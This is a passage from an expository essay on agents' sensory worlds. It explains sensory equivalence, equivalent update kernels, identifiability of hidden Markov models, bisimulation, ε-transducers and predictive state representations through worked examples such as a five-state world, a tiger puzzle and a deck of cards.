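Ay and Löhr end with a sketch of how two agents could share a world. Each agent has its own sensors, memory and policy, but there is only one world update kernel, which depends on the actions of both. For the first agent, the outer world consists of the common world together with the second agent's sensors, memory and actuators, and vice versa. The two outer worlds overlap only in the common world, so any distinction that both agents can draw must be about that world. Each agent may also draw distinctions that the other cannot.

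Two agents can watch the same world and have very little information in common. Suppose a second passive observer joins the first in the five-state world, with a sensor that reads 1 in state 1 and 0 in every other state. It can separate the starting states into {1} and {2, 3, 4, 5}, while the first observer can separate them into {1, 4, 5}, {2} and {3}. The only sets that belong to both observers' σ-algebras are the empty set and the set of all five states.

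The two agents' distinctions may still agree in practice if some states never occur. Ay and Löhr propose that, given a probability for each state, we can match a distinction of one agent with a distinction of the other if the intersection of the two sets has probability one. Taken literally, this would match only sets that have probability one. Requiring the two sets to differ only in states of probability zero would fit their purpose better. If the world always starts in state 1, 2 or 3, the first agent's {1, 4, 5} and the second agent's {1} meet this condition because they differ only in states 4 and 5, so the two agents can treat them as the same distinction.

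Ay and Löhr expect two agents' distinctions to be similar more often than identical. For instance, if the world started in state 4 or 5 one time in a hundred, the two sets would disagree in one case in a hundred. Measuring how close two whole Umwelten are would require a distance between σ-algebras. Ay and Löhr note that probability theorists proposed several such distances in the 1970s, but don't apply them to agents.

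## Changing the world without changing what the sensors report

In the five-state world, the agent's class {1, 4, 5} isn't self-contained, because only state 1 leads out of it. Suppose an engineer rewires the world so that state 1 leads straight to state 4. Starting from state 1, every reading is still a fair toss, so the agent never notices the change. All three states now stay within their class, and the agent's three classes are enough to describe how the world moves. Ay and Löhr prove that a change like this is possible in a large family of worlds.

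### Equivalent update kernels

Definition 8 compares the true update kernel α with an alternative, α′, that has the same states and actions. The two are equivalent if they produce the same sensor process for every starting state and every sequence of actions. Replacing α with an equivalent α′ is a sensor-preserving modification.

The sensor kernel β has to stay as it is. The definition also requires the readings to match from every starting state, which makes it quite strict. If they had to match only for a world that starts in state 4, we could change the other four states however we liked, because the world would never visit them.

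Proposition 10 applies to compact worlds with continuous kernels. In any such world, replacing α with a suitable equivalent α′ makes the extrinsic σ-algebra equal to the intrinsic one. The replacement leaves all the sensor processes unchanged, so the intrinsic σ-algebra stays the same. Only the extrinsic σ-algebra changes, so that an outside observer needs no more distinctions than the agent can make.

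A space is compact if every sequence of states in it has a subsequence that converges to some state in the space. A corridor that includes its two end points is compact, but an endless corridor isn't, because something could roll along it forever without converging to any position. A kernel is continuous if a small change in the state makes only a small change in the probabilities. An alarm that always sounds at 30 degrees and never sounds below that isn't continuous, because its chance of sounding jumps from 0 to 1. Noise in the alarm would usually smooth out the jump. Worlds with finitely many states always meet both conditions.

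### How the proof works

The proof first assigns each state w a sensor future F(w), the table of sensor processes from that state, one for each sequence of actions. Two states have the same future exactly when they are sensorily equivalent. Because the kernels are continuous, F is continuous too. The world is compact, so the set of all futures that occur is also compact.

The next step is to choose one representative from each class of equivalent states. A standard selection theorem for continuous maps on compact spaces guarantees that we can do this in a measurable way. We can write r(w) for the representative of w's class. The new kernel lets every state move as its representative does:

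α′(w₂ | w, a) = α(w₂ | r(w), a).

Ay and Löhr prove by induction on the number of readings that the readings keep their probabilities. A single reading keeps its probabilities because β hasn't changed. Now suppose that α′ preserves the probabilities of all strings of n − 1 readings, from every state. A world that starts in w first produces s₁ with probability β(s₁ | w). It then moves as r(w) would have moved in the original world, and by assumption the remaining n − 1 readings have their original probabilities from whatever state it reaches. Since w and r(w) give the first reading with the same probabilities, the whole string has the probability it originally had from r(w). This is also its original probability from w, because the two states are equivalent.

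All members of a class now have the same next-step probabilities, so the agent's current class determines the probabilities of its next class. The new extrinsic σ-algebra is therefore no larger than the intrinsic one. By Proposition 6, it can't be smaller either, so the two are equal.

### Choosing representatives in an infinite world

This proof depends on the word "measurable". For example, a cart might roll at random along a corridor 20 metres long, with a microphone in the middle. The microphone gives a noisy reading of the cart's distance but doesn't show which side it is on. If the rules for the cart's motion on the left mirror those on the right, then the positions 6 metres left and 6 metres right of the microphone are sensorily equivalent.

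Suppose we always choose the position on the right as the representative. Under α′, a cart 6 metres to the left then turns up near the 6-metre mark on the right one step later. An onlooker would see it leap across the corridor, but the readings would show nothing odd. (In this world the agent's distinctions were self-contained from the start, so α′ isn't needed. It only illustrates the construction.)

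Suppose instead that we choose the left for some distances and the right for others, in a pattern so irregular that the set of "left" distances has no well-defined length. Such sets exist if we accept the axiom of choice. The chance that the cart is on the left two steps from now would then depend on the size of that set, so it would be undefined, and α′ would not be a usable kernel.

Compactness makes such choices unnecessary. Without it, there may be no Borel choice of representatives, Borel being the usual standard of measurability. The Borel sets are those we can build from open sets, such as intervals, with "not" and countable "and" and "or". Kechris and Wolman (2024), in *Invariant uniformization*, study "smooth" equivalence relations, where a Borel function can give each class its own label. Sensory equivalence is smooth if there are finitely many actions, because the sensor future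 can serve as the label. But Kechris and Wolman point out that some smooth relations have no Borel way of picking one member from each class.

Ay and Löhr can still construct an equivalent α′ for a non-compact world if they require only universal measurability, a weaker condition. The kernel must then be measurable relative to every probability distribution over the states, which is enough for all the probabilities in the sensor process to exist. However, the σ-algebra involved is no longer countably generated, and the new extrinsic distinctions may not be jointly measurable in state and action.

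This drawback doesn't arise in many familiar worlds. A theorem of Kechris and Wolman implies that a smooth relation allows a Borel choice if each class is a countable union of compact sets. In an endless corridor or ordinary three-dimensional space, continuous kernels make every class a closed set. Each closed set is the union of its parts within 1 metre of a fixed point, within 2 metres, and so on, and each part is compact. So with finitely many actions, the construction also works in these worlds. In larger worlds, such as one whose states are infinite lists of whole numbers, there can be no Borel choice. Even then, this rules out only this way of building α′, and some other Borel kernel might still work.

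### A world that settles and a world that alternates

In the five-state world, states 2 and 3 are each alone in their class, so each represents itself. Any member of the class {1, 4, 5} can represent it, and the choice greatly changes how the world behaves. The table gives the next state under the true kernel and under two equivalent ones. "2 or 3" means each with probability ½.

| Present state | True kernel | State 4 as representative | State 1 as representative |
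|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 or 3 |

With state 4 as representative, the world is in state 4 after one step, wherever it started, and stays there. With state 1 as representative, the world goes from state 4 to state 2 or state 3, then back to state 4, and keeps alternating this way. The sensor reading is certain in states 2 and 3, but a fair random move decides which of the two the world enters, so the reading on that step is still a fair coin toss, independent of all the others. From any state in {1, 4, 5}, the agent therefore sees an endless run of fair coin tosses in both worlds.

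Ay and Löhr remark that states 1 and 4 could also share any weighted mixture of their original moves. Suppose both go to state 2 or 3 with total probability λ, split evenly, and to state 4 otherwise. The readings are fair tosses whatever λ is, so the agent cannot estimate λ, however many readings it collects. In the long run, each visit to state 4 leads to λ visits to state 2 or 3 on average, so the world spends λ/(1 + λ) of its time in those two states, or a third when λ = ½.

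The remark does not mention state 5. If λ is zero, state 5 can stay where it is, because states 1 and 4 never leave the class either. But if state 1's original move has any weight, states 1 and 4 sometimes leave the class, while an unchanged state 5 never does. The readings are still right, but an outsider would need to distinguish state 5 from states 1 and 4 to predict the next class. To make the agent's classes self-contained, state 5 must also go to states 2 and 3 with probability λ/2 each.

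### A test for any change

These examples all keep the same thing fixed, and we can turn it into a general test. An update kernel α′ is equivalent to α exactly when, for every state w and action a,

Σ α′(w₂ | w, a) F(w₂) = Σ α(w₂ | w, a) F(w₂),

where the sums run over possible next states and F is the sensor future under the original kernel. In words, the average sensor future over the next states has to stay the same. With infinitely many states, integrals replace the sums.

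If the averages agree, the induction from the proof of Proposition 10 works almost unchanged. After the first reading, the world moves according to α′, the shorter strings have their original probabilities from each next state, and the average of those probabilities is the same as under α. Conversely, suppose α′ is equivalent to α. Then for any w, a and first reading s₁, the two kernels give the same value for β(s₁ | w) times the average probability of the later readings. Summing over s₁ removes the factor β, since the probabilities of the first reading add up to one, and leaves the equation above.

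We can apply the test to each state and action separately, and any mixture of two equivalent kernels passes it. This confirms the remark about weighted mixtures, as far as the readings are concerned. A state's transition probabilities can also be replaced with those of any state in its class, because equivalent states have the same average future one step ahead, even if their transition probabilities differ.

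In the five-state world, the probability distribution of future readings from state 4 is an even mixture of the distributions from states 2 and 3. A string of n readings that begins with 0 has probability (½)ⁿ⁻¹ from state 2 and 0 from state 3. The average is (½)ⁿ, which is the string's probability from state 4. For strings that begin with 1, the probabilities from states 2 and 3 are swapped, so the average is the same.

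From each of the five states, the average next future under the true kernel is that of a fair coin. A new kernel preserves this if and only if each state leads to state 2 and to state 3 with equal probability, because any difference would bias the next reading. An update kernel on five states with one action has 20 free numbers, four for each present state, and this condition removes five of them. The agent's readings do not constrain the other 15.

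The construction in the proof doesn't produce every equivalent kernel. For example, every state could lead to state 2 or state 3 with probability ½ each. After the first step, the sensor would always read the state correctly, and all the randomness would come from the state transitions. In the world that settles in state 4, the state stops changing and all the randomness comes from the sensor. The agent's readings look like coin tosses in both worlds, so it can't tell which source the randomness comes from.

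The tiger example has only two states. If the agent hears correctly 85 per cent of the time, the two states have different distributions over future readings. Only one weighting of those distributions gives a particular average, so no other update kernel on the two states gives the same readings. If the agent hears correctly only half the time, the distributions are identical and every update kernel gives the same readings. In general, the world can always divide its probability differently among states in the same class, meaning states with the same distribution over future readings, without changing what the sensors report. It can change the probability of moving into each class only where different mixtures of the classes' distributions coincide.

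New actions also make the test for equivalence stricter. In the original five-state world, state 4 could lead to state 5 without affecting the readings. With the button described earlier, which distinguishes state 5 from state 4, any chance of moving from state 4 to state 5 would change the sensor process for some sequence of presses, so only kernels that give this move zero probability are equivalent to the true one.

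### Other changes that leave the readings alone

Definition 8 keeps the set of states and changes only how the world moves between them. We can also alter the states themselves.

The mildest change to a world is to rename its states, with each state keeping its sensor readings and moves. For example, swapping the names "left" and "right" for the tiger's position turns the tiger world with good ears into the one with bad ears, including its starting state. The two worlds have the same diagram. They count as different only because "left" also refers to a particular door, which matters when choosing which door to open.

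Sometimes the only way to change a model without changing its outputs is to rename its states. Vanluyten, Willems and De Moor (2008), in *Equivalence of state representations for hidden Markov models*, prove this for models of the smallest possible size under three conditions. Each state must have its own distribution over outputs, the matrix of transition probabilities must have full rank (no row is a weighted sum of the others), and no smaller model may give the same output strings, even one that uses negative numbers as probabilities. One of their examples has three states and three outputs and meets all three conditions, so its only equivalents of that size are the six orderings of its states. If two states share an output distribution but the other conditions hold, there are also equivalent models that have the same output probabilities, apart from the order of the states, but different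 transitions, much as α′ differs from α. Vanluyten and colleagues compare models that each have one starting distribution, which may differ between them, whereas Definition 8 requires a match from each individual starting state.

Another way to alter a world is to add a component that the sensors never register. For example, we could add a hidden coin to the five-state world and flip it at every step, which gives ten states instead of five. The rest of the world may influence the coin, but the coin must not influence the readings or how the rest of the world changes. The hidden switch in the lamp box meets this condition. Rosas and colleagues apply the same idea in reverse to the design of simulations for testing a robot. If the robot is simple, the designers can leave out quantum effects and any regions of the planet it can't reach.

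We can also split a state into copies. If state 4 becomes 4a and 4b, both with the old sensor readings, we can divide the probability of arriving in state 4 between them however we like, as long as each moves on as state 4 did. Another kind of split fixes the outcome of a chance event in advance. State 1 could become 1a, which always leads to state 2, and 1b, which always leads to state 3. Both have different sensor futures from state 1 because the second reading is now certain. But a world that starts in 1a or 1b with equal probability still gives the same readings as one that starts in state 1.

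Merging is the reverse of splitting. Rosas and colleagues call a merger a reduction if the merged states give the right output probabilities and the new model still moves by a rule that depends only on its present state and the latest action and output. They prove that a reduction never changes the interface, and that a merger is a reduction exactly when the merged groups form a bisimulation. In the original five-state world, we can merge only states 4 and 5 this way.

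Sensorily equivalent states cannot always simply be merged. They can be in Moore's machines, because equivalence of outputs and bisimulation coincide there. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro and Panangaden show that in worlds with chance, the relationship between the two depends on how much the agent can observe and in what way. In the five-state world, anyone who merges states 1, 4 and 5 has to decide where the merged state goes next, and each possible decision is a choice of an equivalent kernel α′.

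If we call the merged state C, the settling kernel gives a three-state world in which C leads to itself. The alternating kernel gives one in which C leads to 2 or 3 and both lead back to C. Within each world, any two states have different sensor futures, so no more states can be merged. From corresponding states, the two worlds also give the same readings with the same probabilities. But they are not the same diagram with different names, because C leads to itself in the first and no state leads to itself in the second. Moore's reduced machines are unique except for the names of their states, but a world that involves chance may not be unique in this way, even if it has exactly one state for each distinguishable future.

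### A perfect model that may be false

Ay and Löhr suggest thinking of α′ as a model of the world that the agent might use. If α′ is equivalent to α, the model is perfect as far as the agent's possible observations are concerned, though it may contain false assumptions about things the agent can't infer. Proposition 10 shows that, in a compact world with continuous kernels, one of these perfect models uses only distinctions that the agent can draw. A real agent might not find this model, because working out the sensor processes may take many restarts from the same state, which most agents don't get.

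Suppose the true five-state world starts in state 1, goes to state 2 or 3 on the second step, and stays in state 4 from the third step on. An agent that uses the settling model wrongly believes that the world is already in state 4 on the second step. An agent that uses the alternating model is right about the first three steps and then wrong on alternate steps forever. Both agents still predict their sensor readings as well as any agent could.

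The models are perfect only for the sensor the agent has. If someone added a lamp that lights whenever the world is in state 2 or 3, it would light only on the second step. This would refute the settling model on the second step and the alternating model on the fourth.

How much a false model can harm the agent also depends on the agent's goals. If it cares only about its readings, it loses nothing by planning with α′, because every plan leads to the same readings with the same probabilities as under α. But it may care about something the readings don't reveal, such as keeping the world out of state 2. Under the settling model, the world never visits state 2 after the start, while under the alternating model it is there a quarter of the time. The agent's observations can't help it choose between the two models.

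## Many mechanisms behind one interface

The settling and alternating models keep the five states of the true world and change only how it moves between them. But a world with quite different states could produce the same readings. Rosas and colleagues therefore take the interface as given and ask which mechanisms would produce it. They want to help engineers test AI agents in simulated worlds before release. Such a simulation should give the agent the same readings as the real environment, with as little computation as possible.

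### Interfaces and transducers

An interface gives the probability of every sequence of readings for every sequence of actions. Rosas and colleagues require it to be anticipation-free, meaning that the agent's future actions cannot affect its past readings. An interface depends on how the world starts, whether in one particular state or in a state chosen at random. Ay and Löhr's equivalent kernels, by contrast, must match from every starting state.

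A world model is a hidden process whose present state, together with the present action, is enough to determine the probability of the present reading, and whose past and present states are not affected by future actions. A transducer is a world model whose next state depends only on the present state, action and reading. It consists of a starting distribution and a kernel κ(s, w′ | w, a), the probability that the world gives reading s and moves to state w′ when it is in state w and the agent takes action a.

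In the worlds described so far, κ(s, w′ | w, a) = β(s | w) α(w′ | w, a). A general transducer also allows the reading to depend on the action, and the next state to depend on the reading. Some world models use an agent's beliefs as their states, and these change with each reading, although it would be odd for a physical world to change because of a sensor reading.

Every interface has at least one transducer, because the complete history of actions and readings can serve as the state. Rosas and colleagues compare this transducer to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget anything. The history grows with every step, so the practical question is how much smaller a model can be.

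### A deck of cards seen only by colour

The main example from Rosas and colleagues is a robot handling a deck of 13 cards. At each step it sees the colour of the top card, but not the number or suit, and then either moves that card to the back or shuffles the deck. A model that tracks the order of the cards has 13! states, or about 6.2 billion. (The paper's figure of 6 × 10¹⁰ is ten times too large.) Rosas and colleagues propose a much smaller model that only counts the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle and has roughly 13² = 169 states.

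These counts are enough the first time through the deck. Suppose seven cards are red and six are black. If the robot has seen three red cards and one black one, four of the remaining nine are red, so the next is red with probability 4/9. But moving cards to the back keeps them in order, so without a shuffle the fourteenth colour is the same as the first. A robot that remembers the order can predict every colour from then on, and the counts no longer help. The interface covers every sequence of actions, including 14 moves without a shuffle, so the counting model doesn't reproduce it. The model works only for a restricted set of policies, those that always shuffle before the first card comes round again.

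A model that reproduces the interface keeps only the order of the cards' colours. Seven red and six black cards have 1,716 colour orders, each matching about 3.6 million arrangements of the 13 cards.

### Where merging stops

Bisimulation reduces the 6.2 billion states to 1,716 by merging states that, for every action, have the same probability of giving each reading and of moving into each group. Two arrangements with the same colour order meet this condition because they show the same colour now, still share a colour order after the top card goes to the back, and are equally likely to reach any given colour order after a shuffle.

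Rosas and colleagues print this definition, but it needs a small correction for general transducers. Suppose states P and Q both give a reading of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then move to "always 0" or "always 1" with equal probability. From P, the world moves to the state that matches the reading, while from Q, the next state is independent of the reading. The printed definition would put P and Q in the same group, even though the second reading always matches the first from P and matches it only half the time from Q. The condition should compare the joint probability of giving a certain reading and moving into a certain group. The two versions agree when the next state doesn't depend on the reading, as in the five-state world and the deck.

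Ay and Crutchfield (2004) studied similar reductions for worlds with infinitely many states in *Reductions of Hidden Information Sources*. In one example, a point moves around a circle by a fixed angle at each step, and the observer sees only whether it is in the upper or lower half. If the angle is a quarter turn, the readings repeat after four steps, and the infinitely many positions reduce to four. If the angle is an irrational fraction of a full turn, any two positions eventually give different readings, so no positions can be merged.

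Merging doesn't always produce the smallest model, because the result depends on the model it starts from. It reduces the original five-state world to four states but the settling model to three. Both reduced models give the same readings from corresponding starting states. Bisimulation can't shrink either of them further, though even three states are more than necessary.

### Counting independent futures

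To see why, we can list the probability of some short strings of readings from each state of the five-state world.

| Starting state | 0 | 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 or 5 | ½ | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Each row is the beginning of the sensor future for one of the agent's three classes. As the last section showed, the top future is the average of the other two. Neither of those two is a multiple of the other, so only two of the three futures are linearly independent. Rosas and colleagues call the number of linearly independent futures the canonical dimension, which is two for the five-state world.

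A world with only two states can therefore look the same to the agent. One state always reads 0, the other always reads 1, and each leads to either of them with probability ½. These are states 2 and 3 under one of the equivalent kernels from the last section, with the three states that the world would never revisit removed. The two-state world matches a start in state 1, 4 or 5 by starting in either of its states with equal probability.

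Cakir, Saleemi and Zimmermann (2021), in *On the Theory of Stochastic Automata*, call a model reduced if no two of its states have the same future, and minimal if no state has the same future as a mixture of other states. In their three-state example, one state always outputs b, another always outputs c, and the third outputs b or c with equal probability on the first step and then repeats that output forever. This model is reduced but not minimal, because we can replace the third state with an even chance of starting in either of the others. They prove that every reduced model has an equivalent minimal one.

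We can find the canonical dimension of a model with n states using only strings of up to n − 1 readings. The empty string gives one independent column, and a model with n states can have at most n. Each increase in string length must add at least one new independent column, because if one length adds none, no greater length will add any either. The same reasoning gave Moore's limit of N − 1 readings.

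Rosas and colleagues take from Cakir and colleagues a theorem that if the canonical dimension equals the number of states, no transducer with fewer states generates the same interface. The theorem holds if the smaller model has to match the original from every starting distribution, but not if it has to match from only one. A lamp that is either lit forever or dark forever has two states and dimension two. But if it starts lit, the interface is unbroken light, and a one-state model is enough. Likewise, if the five-state world always starts in state 1, its interface is a fair coin, which also needs only one state.

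### Models with negative probabilities

In some worlds, the dimension is smaller than the number of states even though no state is a mixture of the others. One example is a box with two coins under separate covers. At each step the agent lifts one cover and sees that coin. The box then closes and tosses both coins again.

| Coins at the start | Chance of heads, left cover | Chance of heads, right cover |
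|---|---|---|
| tails, tails | 0 | 0 |
| tails, heads | 0 | 1 |
| heads, tails | 1 | 0 |
| heads, heads | 1 | 1 |

After the first look, everything is random whatever the starting position was, so the two chances in each row determine the whole future. If we plot each row as a point, we get the corners of a square. Mixtures of three corners fill only a triangle that leaves out the fourth. Ay and Crutchfield point out that the processes a model can generate form a convex set like this one, and that the model needs at least as many states as the set has corners. They discuss models without actions, but the argument also applies here. An ordinary model of the box therefore needs four states if it has to cover every starting position.

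But the canonical dimension is only three, because the future of "heads, heads" equals the future of "tails, heads" plus that of "heads, tails" minus that of "tails, tails". We can drop the "heads, heads" state and represent a start there by weights of 1, 1 and −1 on the other three, in that order. The weights add up to one, as probabilities do. The chance of heads under the left cover is then 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, as it should be, and the chance under the right cover is also correct. After a look, weights of ½ on "tails, heads" and ½ on "heads, tails" correctly describe two fresh tosses.

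Rosas and colleagues call a model of this kind a generalised transducer. If it has finitely many states, we can always reduce it to as many states as its canonical dimension by choosing a set of independent futures as coordinates and writing all the others as weighted sums of them. Ordinary transducers have no such guarantee, and Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding the smallest one.

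The disadvantage is that a simulator can't draw a hidden state when some states, such as "tails, tails", have negative weights, so it can't produce a history of the coins' states. Rosas and colleagues call such models opaque for this reason. But the simulator can still produce the agent's readings, because their probabilities are never negative. It can compute the chance of heads from the weights, draw a result, update the weights and repeat.

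### When two hidden Markov models agree

Ay and Crutchfield trace the question of when two mechanisms produce the same readings to David Blackwell and Lambert Koopmans, who posed it in the late 1950s for Markov chains that an observer sees only through a function of the state. Gilbert (1959), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, counted how many of a chain's transition probabilities the readings can determine. A chain with two dark states and two lit ones, and no linear redundancy among them, has 12 free transition probabilities. The readings determine at most eight quantities, which leaves at least four that can vary as long as no probability becomes negative.

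Ito, Amari and Kobayashi (1990) found a condition that guarantees two hidden Markov models are equivalent, and worked out when equivalent models must meet it. Their paper *Identifiability of hidden Markov information sources and their minimum degrees of freedom* (1992) uses linear algebra to determine exactly when two chains generate the same process.

Linear algebra is enough because we can treat two models, with n and m states, as one model with n + m states. For each string, we list its probability from each of these states. The lists span a space of at most n + m dimensions, and the lists for strings of up to n + m − 1 readings are enough to span it. So if the two models, each with its own starting distribution, give the same probability to every string up to that length, they do so for all longer strings too. A computer doesn't have to check all the short strings, because at most n +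 m of them have independent lists.

An efficient method can check whether two models agree, but finding the smallest model or recovering a model from its readings is harder. *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (2015) describes the work of Ito and colleagues as only a partial solution to identifiability, and says that hidden Markov models with aliased states (states that share the same output distribution) had long lacked a full treatment. Ohta (2020), in *On the Realization of Hidden Markov Models and Tensor Decomposition*, notes that tensor methods find the smallest model in generic cases, but not when the state completely determines the reading.

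"Generic" here means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a model with randomly chosen probabilities would almost certainly not be one of them. *Generic identification of binary-valued hidden Markov processes* (2011) proves that, generically, exactly d! models with d hidden states give the same process, one for each way of naming the states. If the agent in the tiger puzzle only listens, d is two, and the two models are the world with good ears and the world with bad ears.

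Sensory equivalence between states can still be common, because the theorem leaves out models whose transition matrix isn't invertible and models where two states share an output distribution. The five-state world has both properties. Real environments also don't have randomly chosen probabilities. Three cells of the corridor look identical because they are all plain cells, and a motion sensor gives the same reading for a still person and an empty room because it detects only movement.

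### Grouping histories by what they predict

The models so far describe a world outside the agent, but we can also build a model from the agent's own records of actions and readings. Two histories go in the same group if they give the same probabilities for all future readings under every sequence of future actions. These groups are the states of the ε-transducer, which is unique except for the names of its states. If the agent only watches, the model is called an ε-machine. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2020) describes the ε-machine as the one canonical choice among the many hidden Markov chains that generate a process.

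In the tiger puzzle, an agent that knows the probabilities needs to remember only how many more times it has heard "left" than "right" since it last opened a door.

| "Left" minus "right" | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Probability that the next sound is "left" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.829 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.846 |

Each value of this difference gives a different prediction, so the ε-transducer has infinitely many states, even though the tiger can be in only two places. Baltieri and colleagues make the same point with a hidden bit that one action leaves unchanged and another resets at random.

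The deck also needs more states when we build them from histories. After a full pass without a shuffle, the robot knows the exact colour order, which gives 1,716 states. Before that, it may know only part of the order, which adds 1,715 states, starting with a freshly shuffled deck. The total is 3,431, about twice as many as in the model that tracks the colours directly.

The ε-transducer is the smallest predictive model of a world. Rosas and colleagues call a world model predictive if its state contains no information about future readings beyond what past actions and readings provide. The tiger's actual position fails this condition, because someone who knew it could predict the next sound better than someone who knew only the history. States 2 and 3 of the five-state world also fail it, because they determine the next reading before the agent receives it.

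Their Theorem 3 shows that every predictive model reduces to the ε-transducer by bisimulation. Suppose a history h has led a predictive model to state w. Once we know w, h adds nothing to our predictions because the model is a transducer, and once we know h, w adds nothing because the model is predictive. So w and h give the same predictions, and every history that can lead to w belongs to the same group. If we merge all the states that give the same predictions, we get exactly the groups of histories. The merger is a bisimulation because, after any action and reading, every possible next state gives the same predictions as the longer history, so they are all in one group.

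The theorem applies to an agent that uses Bayes' rule to track its beliefs about hidden states. Suppose the five-state world starts in state 1. An agent with the true kernel believes first that the world is in state 1, then that it is in state 2 or 3 with equal probability, and from then on that it is in state 4. An agent with the alternating kernel has the same first three beliefs, but then keeps switching between the second and third. The two agents never settle on the same beliefs about the world, but they both predict a fair toss at every step. If we merge beliefs that lead to the same predictions, each agent is left with a single state.

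### Predictive state representations

A predictive state representation describes a history by the probabilities of tests. Each test pairs a sequence of future actions with a sequence of readings that might follow. Rosas and colleagues cite 2001 work on the idea by Michael Littman and Richard Sutton. Baltieri and colleagues explain that the ε-transducer is the version that includes all possible tests. In practice, researchers usually choose a finite set of core tests from which they can calculate the probabilities of the rest.

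In the tiger puzzle, one core test is enough. Let p be the probability that the next sound is "left". The probability of hearing "left" twice is p − 0.1275 if the agent listens in between, and p/2 if it opens a door. If the tiger is certainly on the left, p is 0.85 and these probabilities are 0.7225 and 0.425, as in the first tiger table. The agent can update p as follows.

- If it hears "left" and then listens again, p becomes (p − 0.1275)/p.
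- If it hears "right" and then listens again, p becomes 0.1275/(1 − p).
- If it opens a door, p becomes 0.5.

These three rules, with a starting value of 0.5, reproduce the whole interface without any reference to a tiger. They are the same whether the agent has good or bad hearing. A single number is enough because the canonical dimension here is two, so the probability of any test is a weighted sum of two quantities, which we can take to be p and the constant 1.

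### How much the agent can learn

Rosas and colleagues say that the ε-transducer determines what an agent can learn about its environment through an interface. This is right as a limit on prediction. Two histories in the same group give the same probabilities for later readings whatever the agent does next, so an agent that relies only on its own readings gains nothing by treating them differently.

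But an agent can also learn about the past. If the five-state world is equally likely to start in any state, a first reading of 0 doubles the probability that it started in state 2. The ε-transducer has only one state here, because every reading is a fair coin toss from the beginning. It leaves out what the agent learned about the starting state, because that doesn't affect future readings. Rosas and colleagues cover inferences about the past separately, with what they call retrodictive beliefs.

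The ε-transducer also describes the best possible predictions for an agent that already knows the interface. An agent normally has to estimate the probabilities from one finite run, which can mislead it, as with the boxes that count button presses.

Rosas and colleagues also write that the beliefs of any optimal predictive agent must eventually reach this model as the agent refines them, but they prove only that merging equivalent beliefs would produce it. An agent could keep distinguishing beliefs that lead to the same predictions. It would use more memory but still predict perfectly. So researchers who examine an optimal agent's internals should expect to be able to work out the ε-transducer's present state from them, but they may also find distinctions that make no difference to the agent's predictions.

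### Small models and interpretable ones

Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single world model is best for every purpose. Generalised transducers can have the fewest states, but they may not describe any possible course of events. The ε-transducer shows what an agent could use to predict its readings, but it may need many more states. An ordinary hidden-state model lets testers follow what happened in the simulated world, though its smallest version may be hard to find.

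Testers may also want to run a model backwards to see how an undesirable outcome came about. This is always possible for a hidden Markov model, where the agent only watches, but it can be impossible when the agent also acts. For example, a device might show the action the agent took one step earlier. In reverse, it would have to show an action the agent had not yet taken, so the reversed process isn't a transducer. The deck with shuffling can't run backwards either. If we replaced the shuffle with a move that brings the bottom card to the top, the robot could undo every move, and the model would be reversible.

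The number of states is only a rough measure of the resources a simulation needs. Storing the deck's kernel as a table would take an entry for each of 6.2 billion arrangements, but a program can simulate the deck by storing 13 cards and shuffling them when asked. The tiger's ε-transducer has infinitely many states, yet a program can simulate it with one number and three short rules. The trade-off matters more when someone has to write out the whole table or search all the states than when the simulation only has to run.

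A smaller model may also leave out what the testers want to know. Suppose they care whether the robot leaves the ace of spades on top of the deck. The robot can't tell a simulation with 1,716 colour orders from one with 13 real cards, so it will behave the same way in both. But only the simulation with real cards includes an ace of spades.

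## Worlds that look alike only while the agent keeps to one policy

The counting model of the deck matches the real deck only for a robot that always shuffles in time. So whether two worlds look alike to an agent can depend on its policy.

### Actions the agent never takes

Ay and Löhr examine this for an agent without memory, so that the state of the world determines how likely the agent is to take each action. They look for an alternative update kernel α′ that agrees with the true kernel α, in each state, on every action the agent might take there. (If there is a continuous range of actions, the kernels may also disagree on a set of actions with total probability zero.) While the agent keeps its policy, the world moves in the same way under both kernels, whatever state it starts in, so even an outsider who could see the hidden states would notice no difference. If the agent changes its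 policy, the world may move differently under α and α′.

In the five-state world, for example, the button moves the world from state 5 to state 2. If the agent never presses the button, α′ can treat it as doing nothing, and an outsider can then merge states 4 and 5. If the agent starts pressing it, α and α′ give different readings and the merger no longer works.

Now suppose the agent presses after every 1 and waits after every 0. In state 5 the reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the agent presses half the time, and α′ must match α on the effect of the button there. The kernels can now differ only for pressing in state 2, where the reading is always 0, and for waiting in state 3, where it is always 1. A noisy sensor helps here because it makes the agent try more actions in each state. In a finite world where every reading is possible in every state, and the policy uses every action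 after some reading, α′ must equal α everywhere.

### A controller that never holds for long

Baltieri and colleagues show how much simpler an environment can become once the policy is fixed. They use the hidden bit from the last section. A "reset" action sets the bit by a fair coin flip, and a "hold" action leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit, and we can assume this reading is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

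If the first reading after a reset is 1, the agent should believe that the bit is 1 with probability 0.8. Each further 1 it reads while holding multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1 and then 64:1 (beliefs of 0.8, 0.941 and 0.985), and they can keep rising without limit. If the belief is p and the agent holds again, the next reading is 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, so every new belief gives a new prediction. A model that covers all action sequences therefore needs infinitely many states, as the ε-transducer of the tiger puzzle does.

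Baltieri and colleagues then connect the environment to a simple controller. The controller resets the bit, holds once, and holds again if the reading after the first hold is 1. Then it starts over. With this controller, only five situations can arise.

| Situation | Next action | Belief that the bit is 1 | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to reset | reset | makes no difference | 0.5 |
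| First hold, after reading 1 | hold | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| First hold, after reading 0 | hold | 0.2 | 0.32 |
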